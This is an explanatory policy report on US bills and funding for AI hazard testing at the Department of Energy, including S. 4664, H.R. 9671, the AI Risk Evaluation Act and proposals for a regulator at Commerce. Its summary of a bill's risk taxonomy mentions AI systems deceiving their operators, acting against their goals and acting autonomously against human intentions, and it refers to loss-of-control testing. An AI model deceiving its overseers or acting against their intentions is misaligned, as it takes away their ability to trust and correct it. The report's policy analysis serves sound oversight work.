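Congress has paid for a good deal of AI work at DOE since 2023, but it does not appear to have passed a law that requires the department to test models for hazards or sets aside money for such tests. It came closest in 2024, when committees in both houses approved bills on DOE's AI research, but neither bill reached a floor vote. A 2025 bill would go further and require companies to submit their models to DOE. Most of the newer proposals would put the testing under the Commerce Department instead.

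### Authorising a programme and paying for it

Congress usually supports a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, a law that creates the programme, sets out what the agency must or may do, and often names a sum that Congress may provide later. It then passes an appropriation, a law that lets the agency spend money from the Treasury. An authorisation of $300 million therefore gives an agency nothing to spend by itself, and the appropriations committees can recommend all of it, some of it or none.

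Under the 2023 order, DOE had to build its tests from available appropriations. It did not necessarily need a new authorisation, because it already had broad powers over research and nuclear weapons, and the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2021 had given it an AI research programme. Officials could pay for tests from general budget lines, much as Los Alamos paid for its biology trial from its own research budget. But tests funded this way compete for money every year with other work a laboratory could do, and Congress has no separate budget line to protect or question.

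### FASST and its $12 billion

In July 2024, DOE proposed Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), a large programme to build AI for the department's own missions. Senators Joe Manchin, who chaired the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski sponsored a bill to create it, S. 4664. Under the U.S. Senate's original text, FASST had four parts:

- collecting and preparing scientific data for training AI;
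- building computers and other infrastructure, including early-stage testbeds;
- developing safe and trustworthy models; and
- adapting models to problems in science, energy and national security.

Most of FASST's safety work came under the third part. Within three years, DOE would have to develop its own leading models and start research on AI risks and alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend. It would also have to deploy "counter-adversarial" AI against threats to infrastructure, energy security and nonproliferation, and against biological and chemical threats. The list resembles the one in section 4.1(b), but here DOE would use AI to predict and prevent such threats rather than test whether someone else's model creates them.

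The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion. It set aside at least 10% for education and training, and at least $30 million a year for each of at least eight research centres at the laboratories. These minimums came to $480 million a year, a fifth of each year's amount. The bill reserved nothing for safety, so DOE could have spent most of the rest on computers.

### The risk programme in the Senate bill

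A separate part of S. 4664 came closer to section 4.1(b). It required the secretary of energy to run a "comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI systems, in consultation with the defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence agencies. The secretary had to draw up a taxonomy, or classified list, of risks (classified in the sense of sorted, not secret). It had to include an AI system's ability to:

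- generate information at a given level of secrecy;
- help produce nuclear weapons information;
- help create any of the order's six hazards, or a radiological one;
- help create malware and other serious cyber threats;
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceive its operators or act against their goals; and
- act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The bill's radiological and cyber items filled the two gaps in the order's list. The item on secrecy was also useful, because a chatbot could reveal restricted data without helping anyone build a working bomb. The last two items would have given DOE a statutory interest in tests for autonomy and loss of control, but a few weeks after Manchin introduced the bill, DOE and Commerce agreed that Commerce would handle those tests.

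The taxonomy was the only specific product the bill required from the risk programme. The bill did not require DOE to test any particular models or require companies to provide them, and it set no pass mark. But it would have required the secretary to report to Congress every year on each programme's progress, findings and spending. Section 4.1(b) had no such requirement, and an annual report would have made it much easier to tell whether DOE was doing the work.

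The bill cited section 4.1(b) only in its findings, the opening statements that explain why Congress is acting, so the risk programme did not depend on the order. If Congress had passed the bill in 2024, Trump's revocation would have made that one finding out of date, but DOE would still have had to evaluate AI risks until Congress repealed the requirement.

### The money disappears in committee

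The Senate energy committee advanced the bill on 19 November 2024, two weeks after the election. By then Manchin and Murkowski had replaced the whole text. The version Congress published afterwards kept the risk programme and the instruction to train 500 researchers. It added two items to the taxonomy: vulnerability to cyberattacks on data, and any other emerging risk the secretary identified.

The U.S. Senate's replacement text removed the $2.4 billion, along with the minimum amounts for training and for each research centre. It authorised money only for screening laboratory visitors from certain foreign countries. DOE could still have asked the appropriators to pay for FASST, but it could no longer point to a sum that Congress had already endorsed. The change may have made the bill easier to pass, but it would also have left the department with a long list of new duties and no agreed budget,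 as the order had.

The bill would have written the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies into DOE's founding statute, under a slightly different name. The office's mission would have included informing decisions about the accidental or deliberate misuse of technology. A statutory office would have been harder for the department to reorganise in November 2025.

### The smaller House bill

Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), on 18 September 2024. The bill would have rewritten the AI research programme in the fiscal 2021 defence law and authorised $300 million a year for it, an eighth of the Senate's original figure.

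This bill also called for a taxonomy of AI risks, but it did not specify any risks that DOE had to include, and it did not create a programme to evaluate models against them. DOE would have supported research on the safety and robustness of AI, and worked with Commerce and Homeland Security on counter-adversarial tools. The only testbed the bill required was a data centre for studying how to make AI use less energy, not for testing whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

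| Feature | S. 4664 as introduced | S. 4664 after committee | H.R. 9671 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorised for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No figure | $300 million a year for six years |
| Programme to evaluate AI risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risks the taxonomy must include | Seven | Nine | None specified |
| Duty on companies to provide models | None | None | None |

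The House science committee approved an amended version by voice vote a week after Williams introduced the bill. Congress Docket's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists no later action. The Senate's last recorded action on S. 4664 was to place it on the legislative calendar on 21 November. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked the order. Manchin retired, and Williams lost his seat but in 2025 became head of NNSA, the agency that had been testing Claude.

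### What Congress has paid for since

The budget law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, appropriated $150 million to DOE for "transformational" AI models, which the department could spend without another vote. The laboratories were to work with industry to prepare DOE's scientific data for AI, and to begin developing self-improving models for science and engineering.

The same law gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its nuclear security missions with AI. This is the more likely source of money for hazard testing, because limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is one of those missions. But the wording emphasises using AI, and NNSA does not appear to have announced that any of the money would pay for testing companies' models.

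In December 2025, DOE announced $320 million for the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. The money was for a shared scientific cloud, a consortium to build models, automated laboratories and basic AI research. It probably includes some of the $150 million, since the budget law also refers to a science cloud and transformational models, so adding the two figures would be a mistake. The $320 million was about 13% of what S. 4664 had originally authorised for one year of FASST. DOE did not list hazard testing as a purpose, although some of the teams may check their own models.

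Congress most clearly paid for AI testing at DOE through the budget of CESER, the office behind the Mjölnir testbed, although CESER's AI money also pays for defending the grid. NNSA's nuclear red-teaming has no public budget line. Congress may well have paid for it through NNSA's general or classified funds, but the public budget doesn't show how much it cost or whether the funding has stopped.

### A bill that would compel companies

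Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give DOE what section 4.1(b) lacked: the power to make a company take part. DOE would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems, defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to join it and, on request, hand over materials such as:

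- the system's code;
- its training data;
- its weights; and
- details of its architecture and training.

A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. DOE would offer standardised and classified tests, with red teams as skilled as real attackers, and give each developer a report. The tests would look for evidence of dangers including weaponisation, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

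Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is much stronger than the order, but its ban on deployment applies only to developers that refuse to cooperate. A company could hand over its weights, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The senators left the handling of models that do badly to the later plan, which is reasonable for a new field but would leave the public exposed in the meantime.

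The threshold could also miss some dangerous models, since a specialised model for designing proteins might need far fewer than 10^26 calculations. But because the threshold is a clear number, companies could work out whether the bill would cover them before DOE had tested anything. The bill has not become law, and even if Congress passed it, DOE would need an appropriation to hire the testers.

### A hazard scale for AI

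*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper from November 2026, proposes that NIST, DOE's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and would test them against real incidents.

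This is modeled on DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The comparison is helpful because both systems attach specific precautions to specific dangers, and the order had no equivalent. But DOE sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. An AI model's capabilities are harder to measure. They may change when a user adds a software tool or fine-tunes the weights, so a model could move up a level after its developer has released it.

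Under the framework, independent federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their facilities and models. The paper compares them to bank and nuclear plant inspectors. The examiners would check safeguards while developers were still building a model, rather than after an incident. They would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. DOE's laboratories would help write the standards, but the paper does not place the examiners in a particular department, so another body might enforce them.

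### Should the tests be at DOE, at Commerce or at neither?

The newer bills would mostly assign evaluation to Commerce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within Commerce to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models.

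| Proposal | Main body | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | DOE | Developers join a testing programme before deployment |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Developers of advanced models get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New Commerce regulator | Evaluations of advanced AI |
| FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Assessors licensed through Commerce | Large developers undergo an assessment every six months |
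| November 2026 framework | Several agencies and federal examiners | Developers adopt safeguards that match the hazard level |

DOE has an advantage because its cleared staff can test for the most serious dangers without first getting classified information from others. Its laboratories also have long experience handling hazardous materials. A single department that both tested the model and understood the classified result could warn the developer directly.

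But DOE is now building powerful models through the Genesis Mission, often with the companies it would have to police. An official who needed a company's help to meet a Genesis deadline might be reluctant to block its product. The department is also used to working in secret, which is more appropriate for nuclear weapons than for consumer chatbots, and it has published little on chemistry or biology.

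There are good reasons to put the regulator in Commerce, which already has testing agreements with the main developers and whose standards agency, NIST, is used to writing technical standards. But Commerce's testing centre has a small budget, and the department is less independent because its wider job includes promoting American business. A regulator with power to block a release would need far more staff, and some protection from a White House that wanted a favourable result.

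Some proposals would move much of the work outside government. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft would have CAISI license independent organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced the following month, also relied on licensed assessors. These assessors could hire faster and pay more than a government department. But they would depend on income from assessments, and a company that could choose its assessor might look for a lenient one. They would also have trouble testing for nuclear hazards without access to DOE's secrets.

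The best arrangement is probably a Commerce regulator with the power to demand models, and a separate legal duty for DOE to test them for nuclear hazards and classified chemical and biological hazards. This would keep the final decision away from DOE, which is building its own models. If a law created the regulator without mentioning DOE, nuclear testing would still depend on the non-binding 2024 agreement.

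### The Congress of 2027

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests the subject will be a priority for the new majority.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead the committee. She had already published a plan for AI legislation in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants the federal government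 to have a role in testing. Her committee oversees NIST, while the energy committee handled S. 4664. This gives Commerce a practical advantage, since the senators most active on AI safety would be writing rules for an agency they already supervise.

The parties will find it harder to agree. In mid-September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

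One obstacle is disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws on AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that it must, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined a coalition that told the Senate that Congress should set mandatory standards and require independent audits, but let states go further (ARI, 2026). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would also let states go further. That may please the new majority, but it gives the industry less reason to support the bills.

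The administration may also act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, some members of Congress may think a law is less urgent, although a later president could revoke the policy as easily as Trump revoked the 2023 order.

For DOE's part of the work, Congress has an easier option than creating a regulator. Every year it passes a defence authorisation law that covers NNSA, and it has to pass some kind of spending law to keep DOE running. A short clause in the authorisation law could require NNSA to test frontier models for nuclear hazards and report the results to the relevant committees in secret, and a line in the spending law could fund the work. Neither provision would force a company to hand over its weights, but NNSA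 could start with open models.
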